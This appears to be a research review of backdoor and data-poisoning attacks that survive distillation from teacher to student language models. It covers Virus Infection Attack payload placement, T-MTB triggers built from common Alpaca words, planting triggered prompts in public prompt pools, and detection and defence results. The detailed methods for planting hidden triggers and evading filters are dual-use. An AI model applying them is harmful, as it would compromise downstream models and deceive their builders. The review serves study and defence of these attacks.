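Training the student on the teacher's token probabilities (logit distillation) instead of its text made little difference. The student's rate rose by 1.8 points on the distilled tasks and 4.2 points on the confined target task, and fell by 3.8 points on unseen tasks. These changes are small compared with the differences between runs. Logits matter more when the payload isn't visible in the text, but here the text was already full of adverts.

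### A payload inside unrelated answers

Ordinary poisoning adds whole rows about the attacker's subject to the teacher's training data. Liang and colleagues' Virus Infection Attack (VIA) instead inserts the payload into the answer of a normal row about another subject.

One poisoned row is a travel itinerary for Africa in which the sentence "People think that Donald Trump is bad!" appears in the middle of a Kenyan safari, after which the itinerary continues as before. A teacher trained on rows like this learns that the sentence can appear in an answer to almost anything. In the data that one such teacher generated, a similar sentence appeared in a letter to an estate agent about houses with large gardens.

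Where the payload is inserted has a large effect. Liang and colleagues looked for common phrases that many different continuations can follow. No single continuation is very likely after such a phrase, so the inserted sentence has less competition.

They poisoned 2% of the teacher's rows, as in their tests of ordinary attacks. When the payload followed such phrases, the infection rate for the Trump claim was 72% to 86%, depending on the length of the phrase. It was 29% to 62% for the false value of e and 66% to 88% for the claim about OpenAI. The ordinary versions of these attacks had infected at most 1.10% of answers. When VIA put the payload at the start of the answer, the rates were only 1.30%, 0.16% and 0.36%, respectively.

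The teachers in the successful versions often gave the payload in more than half of their answers, which is strange because a model that reproduced its training distribution would give it in about 2%. Liang and colleagues' analysis helps explain why some positions work better than others, but not why the rate rose so far above 2%.

Drawing the prompts from the same datasets as the teacher's training rows also helped the attack somewhat. The infection rate might be lower for a builder whose prompts were quite different.

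VIA can also carry backdoors. The inserted text is then a short instruction about how to reply when a user asks a certain question, and that question contains the trigger. Liang and colleagues also tried a mixed variant, in which half of the poisoned rows are ordinary backdoor examples and half are VIA rows. For the refusal payload, the table shows the teacher's attack success rate and the infection rate of its data, in per cent.

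| Attack | Ordinary: success | Ordinary: infection | VIA: success | VIA: infection | Mixed: success | Mixed: infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00 | 0.02 | 58.29 | 56.92 | 100.00 | 78.72 |
| CTBA | 99.50 | 0.40 | 27.50 | 64.15 | 99.00 | 64.55 |
| MTBA | 96.50 | 0.25 | 42.71 | 26.25 | 98.50 | 34.57 |
| Sleeper | 54.00 | 0.00 | 47.50 | 61.82 | 69.50 | 66.42 |
| VPI | 98.50 | 0.00 | 53.50 | 61.22 | 100.00 | 61.97 |

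VIA raised the infection rate from almost zero to more than half in four of the five attacks, but the teacher became much less reliable at refusing when the trigger was present. Liang and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that there seems to be a trade-off between poisoning and infection.

Attack success did not fall in every case. For jailbreaking, it stayed between 86% and 93%, though this may mean little because these teachers started from a pretrained model and may have had few refusals to overcome. Success rose to around 70% for the claim that OpenAI is the best technology company, which ordinary poisoning had barely taught.

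With VIA alone, the BadNets teacher refused 58% of triggered prompts and put the payload text into 57% of its answers to ordinary prompts. These rates measure slightly different things, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. But they suggest that the trigger had little effect and that the teacher had something close to a bias that needs no trigger.

The mixed variant restored the teacher's attack success while keeping the infection rate high, so the teacher can largely avoid the trade-off. But the ordinary half of the poison still puts almost nothing into the synthetic data, so the only poisoned text the student trains on is the kind that VIA inserts. Liang and colleagues therefore warn that the mixed variant does not guarantee a high success rate in later models.

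Plain VIA went through the same five-generation test as the ordinary attacks, and this time the attack success rate stayed stable and sometimes rose. This makes sense for a claim about Trump or OpenAI, because the student reads the claim thousands of times and can repeat it. A trigger is harder to learn this way because it appears inside the stored answers and never in the stored prompts.

### Reach and visibility

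A payload that appears in a large share of rows is also easy to find. If the infection rate is r and someone reads n randomly chosen rows, the chance of finding at least one payload is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Someone who read 50 rows from the broad advert attack would find about 35 adverts, including some for Gibble Sheets after simple sums. In the confined attack, 50 rows would contain three or four adverts, and the reader would have a 97% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.2% of the prompts had asked for review summaries, that chance would fall to about 7%. The adverts would then be hard to find, but a student would also have very few to learn from.

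A reader can come across a payload without recognising it. A sentence about Trump in a letter to an estate agent is obviously out of place. A shop recommendation in a review summary could pass as helpful, and a reader would have to notice that several summaries recommend the same shop. The American poems are even harder to recognise, because nothing is wrong with any one of them.

An attacker can make a payload less conspicuous, but this sometimes lowers the infection rate. Liang and colleagues had a language model write linking text around the payload instead of simply putting it in quotation marks. The infection rate fell from 58% to 23% for the Trump claim and from 57% to 14% for the false value of e, but stayed at about 58% for the OpenAI claim. Some of the linking text also weakened the message. The letter to the estate agent introduces the Trump claim by mentioning that opinions vary,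 then suggests concentrating on the property.

Automatic checks had mixed results. Chaudhari and colleagues' adverts had lower perplexity than clean answers (7.8 against 14.1), meaning that a language model could predict them more easily, and a model that rated rows for bias scored them much like clean rows. Liang and colleagues' perplexity filter caught 87% of rows with a randomly placed payload, but only 29% when they chose the position and added linking text. It also flagged 14% of clean rows. All of these checks looked at the poisoned rows in the teacher's training set, where each row has to be detected on its own. In the student's data, the same advert may recur hundreds of times, so a reader may notice the pattern. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar effect, using distillation to amplify a suspected model's hidden preferences until they show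 clearly in its text.

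## Triggers made of common words

The biases in the previous section enter a dataset through ordinary prompts, which also makes many of them easy to spot. An attacker who wants a real trigger has a different problem, because the student learns nothing about a rare trigger, while a common one makes the teacher fill the dataset with payloads. De Muri and colleagues looked for a way around this. Their attacker controls the teacher and cannot change the builder's prompts, but can guess where they come from. This is often easy because many builders reuse a few public sets such as Alpaca.

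### Attacks that rehearse the distillation

The first backdoors designed to survive distillation were in image classifiers. In the Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attack (ADBA), which Ge and colleagues published in 2021, the attacker trains a private "shadow" student on the teacher's outputs and adjusts the trigger, a pattern of pixels, until it works on the shadow student too. The attacker must know exactly which dataset the victim will use.

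*Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to text with an attack called ATBA. The models it attacks classify short texts, for example as positive or negative reviews, and the payload is a wrong category. The attacker collects words that occur only in texts of the target category, drops the most obvious ones, and uses a shadow student to search the rest for the best combination. For customer reviews, the search selected "bonus" and "faster".

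Across five tasks, the nine students put between 60% and 99.8% of triggered texts in the attacker's category, although they had trained on clean data. Conventional triggers did much worse. On the customer reviews, their success rate fell from 100% in the teacher to below 20% in the students.

Cheng and colleagues assume that the user distils on the attacker's dataset, which the attacker publishes alongside the teacher. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from a backdoor. Satisfied customers write "bonus" and "faster", so these words would push any review classifier towards "positive". Cheng and colleagues also report that their triggers still worked when the teacher was clean.

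*Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SCAR, an image-classifier backdoor that is dormant in the teacher and active in the student. The attacker solves two nested problems. The inner problem is to distil the current teacher into a stand-in student for a number of steps. The outer problem is to change the teacher so that it labels every image correctly, with or without the trigger, while the stand-in student mislabels the triggered images.

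On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the teacher gave the attacker's label to 1.5% of triggered images. After distillation on clean images, its students did so for 77% to 99.9%. On 50 classes from ImageNet, which has larger images, the rates were 2.1% for the teacher and 53% to 92% for the students. Even a builder who knew the trigger and tried it on the teacher would see almost no sign of the backdoor.

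The pixel pattern may explain more of this than the nested training does. Chen and colleagues optimised the pattern beforehand to mislead an unpoisoned teacher and an unpoisoned student. When they used a plain white patch instead, the students' rates fell to between 1% and 2%. When they kept the optimised pattern and left out the stand-in student, the rates ranged from 5% to 84%.

*BackWeak* (2025) hypothesises that the pattern works on classifiers in general, that SCAR mainly trains the teacher to resist it, and that this resistance is lost in distillation. If so, the pattern works on the student because the student lacks its teacher's resistance, not because it inherited a backdoor. Chen and colleagues report a success rate of zero for unpoisoned models, which would count against the hypothesis if they measured it with the same pattern.

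An earlier image attack, *INK* (2023), comes closer to what De Muri and colleagues did. Its triggers are features found in ordinary images, so the teacher mislabels some clean images during distillation and the student learns from the wrong labels. Those labels are visible examples of the payload, though, and De Muri and colleagues wanted the student to learn the rule without such examples.

### Three ordinary words

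The T-MTB (Transferable Multi-Token Backdoor) attack uses a trigger made of several words that are each common in the expected prompts but rarely appear together. For the Alpaca dataset, the words are "following" (4,585 occurrences), "given" (5,425) and "sentence" (3,792). All three appear together in only 128 of the 52,000 instructions.

For ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared, the trigger words are "business", "python" and "return". For CodeAlpaca, they are "python", "query" and "javascript". In both datasets, the three trigger words never appear together, so the exposure rate for the full trigger is zero. For OpenMathInstruct2, a set of maths problems, the words are "frac" (from the typesetting command for a fraction), "integers" and "triangle", which appear together 34 times in 25,000 problems.

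The attacker fine-tunes the teacher on two kinds of examples. In the poisoned examples, the three words appear at random positions in the instruction and the answer contains the payload. The clean examples have normal answers, and the attacker removes any whose instruction contains even one of the three words. De Muri and colleagues do this to make the two kinds more distinct. A likely side effect is that this training never pairs "given" with a normal answer, so it has no examples to teach the model that one word alone should not produce the payload.

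Each word alone then shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the payload. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the payload is answering in French, that the odds of a French answer are 1 to 8,000 on a plain prompt, and that each trigger word multiplies those odds by 20. One word raises them to 1 to 400, two words to 1 to 20, and all three to even odds. If 13,000 prompts contain exactly one of the words, the teacher will write only about 32 French answers to them. But in logit distillation the student trains on the teacher's probabilities, which are raised on all 13,000 prompts. A student that learns the factor of 20 for each word, and multiplies the factors as the teacher does, will reach even odds on the full trigger even if it never appeared in the student's training data.

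De Muri and colleagues also tried single-word triggers, and the students showed the payload much less often. The result fits this account, since a single word provides only one shift at test time, while the shifts from three words can add up.

The study has two payloads, answering in French and jailbreaking. It is less obvious what the student could learn jailbreaking from. De Muri and colleagues write that the trigger words raise the probability of harmful responses, but Alpaca's prompts are harmless, so the teacher would not refuse them even without a trigger word.

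The signal may be in the first few words of the answer. In the example of a poisoned row, the answer to a request for password-stealing software begins with "Sure". The teacher might therefore be more likely to begin with "Sure" after any trigger word, even when the request is innocent. A student that copied this habit might also begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure", and then be less likely to refuse. The experiments do not test this.

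### Results on four sets of prompts

In the main experiments, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the student was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The two share a vocabulary, so the student can match the teacher's probabilities token by token. De Muri and colleagues tested for jailbreaking with the same harmful requests used for the older backdoors, and for French with 500 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT.

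With the Alpaca trigger, the teacher complied with 99.0% of harmful requests and answered 92.1% of ordinary prompts in French. The table shows how its students behaved after distillation on each set of prompts. Each pair of percentages gives the result without the trigger, then with it. The second column is the sum of the three words' occurrences, so it is an upper limit on the share of prompts that contain at least one of them. The last column shows how often a student of an unpoisoned teacher complied with harmful requests without the trigger.

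| Prompts for distillation | Share with a trigger word, at most | French answers | Harmful answers | Harmful answers, clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 26.5% | 1.9 → 62.8 | 1.9 → 23.9 | 10.0 |
| CodeAlpaca | 33.0% | 1.9 → 50.2 | 2.3 → 8.9 | 9.0 |
| ShareGPT | 11.1% | 3.5 → 13.4 | 2.2 → 7.8 | 9.0 |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 9.3% | 0.2 → 10.6 | 15.8 → 24.0 | 20.0 |

The French payload transferred strongly on Alpaca, the dataset the attacker expected, and nearly as strongly on CodeAlpaca, which the attacker had not anticipated. It transferred much more weakly on the two datasets where the trigger words are less common. Four datasets are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in other ways, but this pattern is what one would expect if single words carried the signal. Programming exercises use "given" and "following" about as often as general instructions do, so the attacker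 did not need to guess the exact dataset.

The evidence that the jailbreak backdoor transferred is weaker outside Alpaca, although De Muri and colleagues write that it did so in almost all cases, including on datasets the attacker had not anticipated. With the trigger, the ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca students complied with 7.8% and 8.9% of harmful requests, while a student of a clean teacher complied with 9.0% without any trigger. The trigger still raised compliance by about six points, because the backdoored teacher's students were unusually safe without it. The attacker had trained that teacher to refuse harmful requests when the trigger was absent. It complied with 3.1% of them, against 10.0% for the original model, so a builder who compared the two on an ordinary safety test would choose the backdoored one.

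Triggers made of mathematical words transferred poorly to other subjects, at least for the French payload, perhaps because those words are rare outside maths. "Frac", for example, occurs 3,521 times in the maths problems but 48 times in Alpaca and three times in CodeAlpaca, so training on general or coding prompts would rarely expose a student to that word's shift.

The best comparison with the older backdoors uses Llama 2 for both teacher and student, with Alpaca prompts. The T-MTB student complied with 25.3% of triggered requests, compared with at most 5.7% for the students of teachers with older backdoors. The RLHF-p teacher was almost as compromised as the T-MTB teacher, so differences in how compromised the teachers were cannot explain the whole difference between the students.

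### Changing the number of prompts with a trigger word

De Muri and colleagues also tested the role of single words directly. They split Alpaca into instructions with none of the three trigger words and instructions with at least one. Using the same teacher throughout, they distilled one student on the first group alone and others on the first group plus increasing amounts of the second. For both payloads, the backdoor was stronger in students whose data had a larger share of prompts with a trigger word. The datasets also grew, but more prompts without the trigger words would have taught the student almost nothing about them.

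In a further version, the researchers added the prompts with all three trigger words first, then those with two, and finally those with one. Most of the backdoor effect appeared when the prompts with one trigger word were added, so the 128 Alpaca prompts that contain the complete trigger do not account for most of it. The prompts with one trigger word were also by far the most numerous and always came last, so the experiment does not show whether one such prompt has more effect on the student than a prompt with all three.

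The researchers chose trigger words in six ways, from the most frequent words in a dataset to words that never occur in it. More frequent words generally transferred better, most clearly for French, but no method was best for every dataset.

### Guessing several datasets

An attacker who is unsure which prompts a builder will use can take trigger words from several datasets. De Muri and colleagues tested this with a jailbreak teacher. When its trigger words came only from Alpaca, students distilled on ShareGPT prompts complied with 7.8% of triggered requests. Adding words from ShareGPT raised compliance to 37.7%, and adding words from CodeAlpaca as well raised it to 59.9%, which the paper reports as its headline figure of about 60%. The CodeAlpaca words probably helped because the two datasets share much of their vocabulary. For example, "query" occurs 1,282 times in ShareGPT and "javascript"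 723 times.

The tests also changed as the attacker anticipated more datasets. De Muri and colleagues inserted every word from the attacker's pool into each test prompt, so the number of inserted words could rise from three to nine. Some of the measured increase may come from this longer trigger rather than from anything extra the student learned.

Preparing for more datasets also made the backdoor less effective. On Alpaca prompts, the French backdoor succeeded 62.8% of the time when the attacker had anticipated only Alpaca, 31.1% with three datasets and 12.9% with four. On maths prompts, it succeeded less than 1% of the time with four datasets, even though maths was one of them. In the abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, De Muri and colleagues conclude that partial knowledge of the dataset is often enough. The French results on CodeAlpaca support this well,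 but the maths results show that the backdoor can fail even when the attacker has anticipated the right dataset.

### Students that misbehave without the trigger

De Muri and colleagues repeated the Alpaca experiment with three other pairs of models. The table's last column gives the student's Conditional Gap, as Fu and colleagues define it. All other figures are percentages of answers that showed the payload.

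| Payload | Teacher and student | Teacher: without → with | Student: without → with | Student's gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 3B | 4.3 → 98.4 | 45.3 → 63.3 | 18.0 |
| Harmful answers | Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 7B | 3.1 → 96.3 | 5.1 → 25.3 | 20.2 |
| Harmful answers | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B | 4.0 → 98.1 | 21.1 → 20.7 | −0.4 |
| French answers | Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 3B | 2.8 → 82.9 | 1.7 → 49.7 | 48.0 |
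| French answers | Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 7B | 4.1 → 89.8 | 1.9 → 62.8 | 60.9 |
| French answers | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B | 4.1 → 89.8 | 3.3 → 68.6 | 65.3 |

The Qwen student had the highest jailbreak success rate of the three when the trigger was present, but it also complied with 45.3% of harmful requests without it, so most of its misbehaviour did not depend on the trigger. The Mistral student complied equally often with and without the trigger. In both cases the payload seems to have passed from teacher to student, but its dependence on the trigger became much weaker in Qwen and disappeared in Mistral.

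The Llama 2 student had a much lower success rate than the Qwen student but a slightly larger gap, and it was the only one of the three that stayed fairly safe without the trigger. De Muri and colleagues acknowledge that the other two students were unaligned even without the trigger, but they still present the table as confirmation that the method generalises to other model families, which overstates the jailbreaking results.

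The payload may not have come from the backdoor in those two cases, because distillation can weaken a student's refusals even when the teacher is clean. In the Llama 3 experiments, students of a clean teacher complied with about 10% of harmful requests after training on most datasets, but 20% after training on the maths problems. The table has no Qwen or Mistral student with a clean teacher, so Mistral's 21% could reflect a general weakening of refusals rather than the backdoor. The 18-point gap in Qwen is better evidence that the student learned something specific to the trigger words.

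The French payload stayed conditional on the trigger in all three pairs. A student of a clean teacher almost never answers an English prompt in French, so no general weakness could be mistaken for the backdoor. (The Llama 2 student's French figures are identical to those of the Llama 3 student on Alpaca, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.) But the large gaps between prompts with and without the trigger do not prove that the students learned these particular words, because the prompts without the trigger had no words inserted. Other stray words might have worked too, as the wrong letter pairs did on some of the students that Sumit and colleagues trained.

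How the builder trains the student also affects how much its harmful behaviour depends on the trigger. De Muri and colleagues kept the usual Llama 3 pair and Alpaca prompts but cut the student's learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, to a quarter of its normal value. At the normal rate, the student complied with 2.0% of harmful requests without the trigger and 23.9% with it. At the lower rate, it complied with 31.6% and 39.9%, so its compliance depended much less on the trigger.

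At five times the normal rate, the student complied with 78.9% of triggered requests, but its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 0.60 to 0.38. Across the variations in the builder's training choices that De Muri and colleagues tried, the attack's success rate ranged from 11% to 79%. They call the attack robust to these choices, and the backdoor did transfer to some extent in every variation.

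Sumit and colleagues also found that distillation can loosen a trigger condition. When their "tq" trigger appeared at a random place in the instruction, the student was less selective than its teacher in all nine teacher–student pairs. T-MTB also places its trigger words at random, though its students rarely or never see the complete trigger during distillation. Distillation can also narrow a condition. The Gemma teachers in Sumit and colleagues' study responded to "tq" anywhere in the instruction, but their students responded only when it came at the end.

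If the student complies with harmful requests even without the trigger, the attacker has failed, because a student that complies with 45% of them will not pass an ordinary safety test. The builder still ends up with a damaged model, and may blame the distillation prompts or the training settings rather than the teacher.

### Token probabilities and published text

The main limit of T-MTB is that De Muri and colleagues demonstrated it with logit distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's probabilities. A builder can collect these when running an open-weight model, or when a hosting service returns them. Most open datasets contain only text, so someone who trains on the published Alpaca answers gets none of the slight shifts in probability that the attack relies on. A builder is at risk when running the Alpaca instructions through a backdoored teacher and training a student on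 its probabilities. The attacker also needs full control over the teacher's fine-tuning, and De Muri and colleagues leave open whether poisoning a small part of its training data would be enough.

With the French payload, however, the teacher's sampled answers may show signs of the backdoor, although De Muri and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the trigger words so rarely occur together. At a success rate of 92.1%, the 128 Alpaca prompts with the full trigger would yield about 118 French answers. The teacher also answered 4.4% of ordinary test prompts in French when nobody had inserted the trigger, compared with 0.2% for the original model. If it did the same on Alpaca, the dataset would contain roughly 2,300 French answers, and someone who read 50 random rows would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one.

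So the student may have learned some of the French backdoor from visible French answers in the distillation data, not only from the teacher's probabilities. Counting those answers, or training a student only on the text, would help to separate the two routes. The jailbreak payload would leave fewer visible signs on such harmless prompts.

Text seems to transmit a backdoor much less effectively when the trigger is absent from the data, as it was for the refusal backdoor that Mansurov and colleagues tested. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a different backdoor transferred through the teacher's probabilities on 90,000 rows of number sequences, but needed a dataset 50 times larger to transfer through sampled text.

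## A few triggered prompts in the prompt pool

An attacker who can add prompts to the pool does not have to guess which words a builder's prompts will contain, as De Muri and colleagues' attacker did. The trigger can be an uncommon word, so the backdoor stays inactive on almost all of the builder's other prompts, and the added prompts, which contain the trigger, raise the exposure rate from about zero.

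Each added prompt is an instruction with no answer attached, and a clean teacher would respond to it normally. The payload appears only when the backdoored teacher responds. The attacker therefore needs some influence over both the teacher and the pool, but does not have to write any bad answers into the builder's data.

### How outside prompts reach a pool

The simplest way for triggered prompts to enter the pool is through the teacher's publisher. Fu and colleagues assume that an attacker releases a backdoored model on a public platform, and that users distil it with either general public data or data the attacker supplies. Someone who downloads a specialised model may well use the prompts that come with it, since they suit the model's task.

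Public chat logs are another route, because anyone can contribute to them. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots online, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and published the conversations. Visitors had to consent twice but did not need an account. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), the chatbots lacked the usage limits of a regular ChatGPT account. In just over a year, they collected about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses.

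A small number of heavy users and scripts can produce a large part of such a log. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, analysed a later and larger version of WildChat. They removed 3,099 addresses, fewer than 0.2% of the total, that had each contributed more than 161 conversations or looked like shared networks. These addresses accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the log. The log also had huge spikes of prompts that followed identical templates, for tasks such as translation. In the original version, Zhao and colleagues found that 211 users had sent one jailbreak prompt 3,903 times.

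None of these people seem to have been trying to poison training data, but they show how easily a few contributors can put thousands of similar prompts into a public log. Builders use these logs. WildChat, for example, supplied some of the prompts for the NVIDIA dataset described earlier.

Some projects clean the log before using it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes one that grouped WildChat prompts by their first 100 characters and kept at most five from each group. This removes most copies of a template, but it is not designed to find prompts that share only one uncommon word.

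The third route is through openly shared prompt collections. Open Assistant, for example, gathered its conversations from about 13,500 volunteers, and *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) counts 22,079 usable English prompts in it, under a licence that permits reuse. Such collections suit on-policy distillation well because it needs only prompts. *DOPD* (2026) combines three public sets of science, maths and coding questions. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) takes 100,000 questions from public datasets and discards their answers. This protects a student from poisoned answers but does not remove any triggers in the questions.

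### Fifty prompts in ten thousand

Fu and colleagues measured how many triggered prompts the prompt pool must contain for a student to learn the teacher's hidden behaviour. They used four teacher-student pairs: a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 teacher with a 3-billion student, the same teacher with a 1-billion student, a 7-billion Qwen2.5 teacher with a 1.5-billion Qwen2.5 student, and a 32-billion Qwen3 teacher with an 8-billion Qwen3 student. Every teacher produced the payload on at least 85% of triggered prompts and on at most 10% of other prompts.

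The triggers were natural but infrequent words, placed in background details that do not affect the answer. In one pair of test prompts, the clean version mentions an article about a flower, and the triggered version mentions one about an orchid. Both then ask the model to choose an animal for a community project. Each attack used one fixed trigger, and its position in the prompt varied.

The students were trained by on-policy distillation on about 10,000 prompts, 0% to 5% of which contained the trigger. They generated one answer to each prompt, and none of the answers came from the teacher or the attacker.

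In the main experiment, the payload was compliance with harmful requests. At an exposure rate of 0.5%, or about 50 prompts, the students complied with between 31.7% and 71.7% of triggered requests, depending on the pair. At 2%, or about 200 prompts, compliance was above 60% in several pairs, with a maximum of 89.2%.

The triggered prompts in this experiment were also harmful requests, because the payload can appear only in response to a harmful request. One example mentions an atlas lying beside some planning notes and then asks how to shoplift. A builder who removed harmful requests from the pool would probably remove most of these prompts, even without noticing the trigger.

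Triggered prompts would be less conspicuous in a chat log than in a curated set. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on several datasets, and it flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat but only 0.01% in Alpaca. Most of the flagged WildChat messages were sexual, though, so a cluster of questions about theft might still stand out.

The other three payloads, again tested at 2% exposure, used ordinary prompts, which come closer to a pool in which nothing looks wrong. Students labelled a positive film review as negative with a success rate above 90% in all four pairs, and the false trigger rate was generally below 5%. Success was between 69% and 77% for writing like a pirate. The students also learned to choose an owl over other animals.

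### On-policy distillation and plain text

Fu and colleagues also compared on-policy distillation with three methods in which the teacher writes the answers. They used the two 3-billion-parameter Llama models, 2% exposure and the harmful payload. All methods used the same number of prompts and training steps. The gap is in percentage points, and the other figures are percentages. Each ± shows how much the results varied between runs.

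| Method | What the student trains on | Success with trigger | False triggers | Conditional Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | its own answers, teacher's probabilities | 89.2 ± 8.8 | 15.8 ± 13.8 | 73.3 ± 11.8 |
| Text distillation | teacher's answers | 56.7 ± 10.4 | 6.7 ± 2.9 | 50.0 ± 13.2 |
| Logit distillation | teacher's answers and probabilities | 61.7 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 2.9 | 53.3 ± 5.8 |
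| Logit distillation with the on-policy loss | teacher's answers and probabilities | 53.3 ± 2.9 | 16.7 ± 12.6 | 36.7 ± 10.4 |

On-policy distillation clearly produced harmful answers most often when the trigger was present. Its advantage in the Conditional Gap is less certain, because the student also complied more often without the trigger and the results varied a lot between runs. The figures would be consistent with test sets of about 40 requests per run, where one answer changes the result by 2.5 points.

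The result for plain text may matter more to most builders, since text distillation is so common. About 200 triggered prompts were enough for the student to comply with more than half of triggered requests. By contrast, in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, where nobody added triggered prompts to the pool, students trained on text refused at most 3% of triggered inputs, although their teachers refused 99% or more. The studies used different payloads and models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the added prompts, but the formula for payload rows predicts a difference of this kind. A teacher that succeeds at least 85% of the time would give about 170 harmful answers to 200 triggered prompts, all paired with the trigger.

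Sumit and colleagues' smallest student learned almost nothing about its trigger at the same 2% exposure rate, which in its case meant only 60 triggered prompts. This suggests that the number of triggered prompts matters as well as their share, but the students also differed in size, trigger and payload.

### How the backdoor passes through harmless answers

In text distillation, a builder could find the 170 harmful answers and delete them. At the start of on-policy distillation, the builder would find none to delete, because the student still refuses harmful requests.

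Fu and colleagues tested whether the transfer depends on the student occasionally complying by chance and the teacher's probabilities then reinforcing those answers. They removed every harmful answer that the student wrote and trained it only on the others. The attack success rate and the Conditional Gap still rose with exposure, much as before, so the teacher's probabilities on harmless answers must be enough to transfer the backdoor.

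This is possible because the teacher's probabilities also cover tokens that the student did not write. Let p(v) be the student's probability for token v, and let δ(v) be the logarithm of the teacher's probability for v with the trigger divided by its probability without it. Fu and colleagues show that, compared with a clean prompt, a triggered prompt adds a push to the student's score for v that is proportional to

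p(v) × [δ(v) − the average of δ],

where the average is weighted by the student's own probabilities.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student begins its answer to a harmful request with "I" (as in "I can't help") 95% of the time and "You" (as in "You can") 5% of the time. The teacher has the same probabilities on a clean prompt, but gives "I" 10% and "You" 90% when the trigger is present. Then δ is −2.25 for "I" and 2.89 for "You", with an average of −1.99. The push towards "You" is 0.05 × (2.89 + 1.99), or about 0.24. This push is the same whichever word the student writes, so deleting the harmful answers does not remove it.

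In two further tests, the researchers changed the teacher's probabilities directly. They had a clean version of each triggered prompt with the same meaning, so they could compare the teacher's probabilities on the two. In the first test, they averaged the teacher's log-probabilities for the two prompts and used the result for both, which removed the difference. The students' triggered behaviour fell substantially, and the Conditional Gap approached zero. This was almost guaranteed, since a teacher that treats both prompts alike cannot teach a student to tell them apart, but it confirms that nothing else in the training was creating the backdoor.

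In the second, more informative test, the researchers kept the difference at its original size but swapped its direction in half of the pairs, so the clean prompt sometimes received the push towards the payload. The Conditional Gap shrank, and in some pairs of models it reversed. Large differences in the teacher's probabilities were therefore not enough unless they consistently pointed towards the payload when the trigger was present.

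Fu and colleagues built a defence on this finding. Before training, a program replaces uncommon words in each prompt with synonyms. The student still answers the original prompt, but wherever the teacher's probabilities for the two versions differ by more than a set threshold, the student trains on the probabilities for the rewritten version. With 2% exposure, this reduced success from 89.2% to 15.0% and false triggers from 15.8% to 5.0%. An older defence called ONION, which deletes words that are improbable according to a language model, reduced success less, to 30.8%.

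Choosing the threshold involves a trade-off, because changing a word also changes the teacher's probabilities for legitimate reasons. With a threshold of zero, the attack's success rate fell to 6.7%, but the student scored only 53.2% on the general-knowledge test MMLU. The student scored 59.8% at the recommended threshold and 64.3% at the loosest one tested, where the attack still succeeded 40.0% of the time. The defence also relies on the trigger being an uncommon word, so it would probably work less well against the common words that De Muri and colleagues used.

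### Sudden learning in image models

Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), largely the same group, found a different pattern in models that take images as well as text. In *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, the trigger was a faint textured patch in the corner of a photograph, and the payload was a refusal to describe the photograph. They again trained the students by on-policy distillation and varied the share of triggered inputs.

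For each student, the table shows the highest share at which it never refused, followed by its attack success rate at the next two shares tested. All results are averages over three runs.

| Teacher and student | Training steps | Highest share with no effect | Success at the next two shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 8B, 8B | 100 | 0% | 34.7% at 2.5%, 97.5% at 5% |
| InternVL2.5 8B, 2B | 100 | 2.5% | 72.0% at 5%, 85.0% at 7.5% |
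| LLaVA-1.5 7B, 7B | 400 | 5% | 3.9% at 7.5%, 99.1% at 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 7B | 400 | 5% | 66.5% at 7.5%, 99.7% at 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 3B | 400 | 7.5% | 72.8% at 10%, 98.6% at 12.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, 7B | 400 | 10% | 99.4% at 12.5%, 99.8% at 15% |

Most students went from no effect to nearly complete success within a narrow range. An intermediate average can also come from runs that were all-or-nothing. The larger Qwen student averaged 66.5%, with a standard deviation of 57.6 points, which implies that two runs succeeded almost completely and one failed.

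The same jump occurs during training. In one experiment with the smaller Qwen student and 10% triggered images, the success rate was zero after 350 steps, 74% after 400 and 98% after 800. At 16 images per step, the student had seen about 560 triggered images by step 350 and about 640 by step 400. A builder who tested the student at step 350 would not have detected the backdoor, even with the right trigger.

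The start is slow because the push described above depends on the student's own probability for the payload. In the earlier example, the push would be nearly 50 times smaller if the student gave "You" a probability of 0.1% instead of 5%. Fu and colleagues derive that the amount of training needed to get a backdoor going is roughly proportional to 1/p₀, where p₀ is the student's initial probability of refusing, so a payload that is ten times less likely at first needs almost ten times as much training. Once refusals become more likely, the push grows, and the student also begins to write refusals that lead to further training on the payload.

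This could also explain why the text models needed so few triggered prompts. A model asked for a caption almost never starts by apologising, whereas a chat model may already give some probability to complying with a harmful request. The explanation would also fit the order of the other payloads, since "negative" is a fairly likely label for a film review and pirate speech is an unlikely way to answer a question. Neither study tests it across payloads.

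The attack works faster when the student writes new answers throughout training, but this is not essential. When Fu and colleagues trained the student on answers it had written at the beginning, the success rate was only 0.4% after 400 steps but reached 98.9% after 800. The attack also still largely worked when they removed all refusals from the student's answers, with success rates between 78% and 99.7% across the six pairs. The same filtering substantially weakened the attack when the teacher had written the answers.

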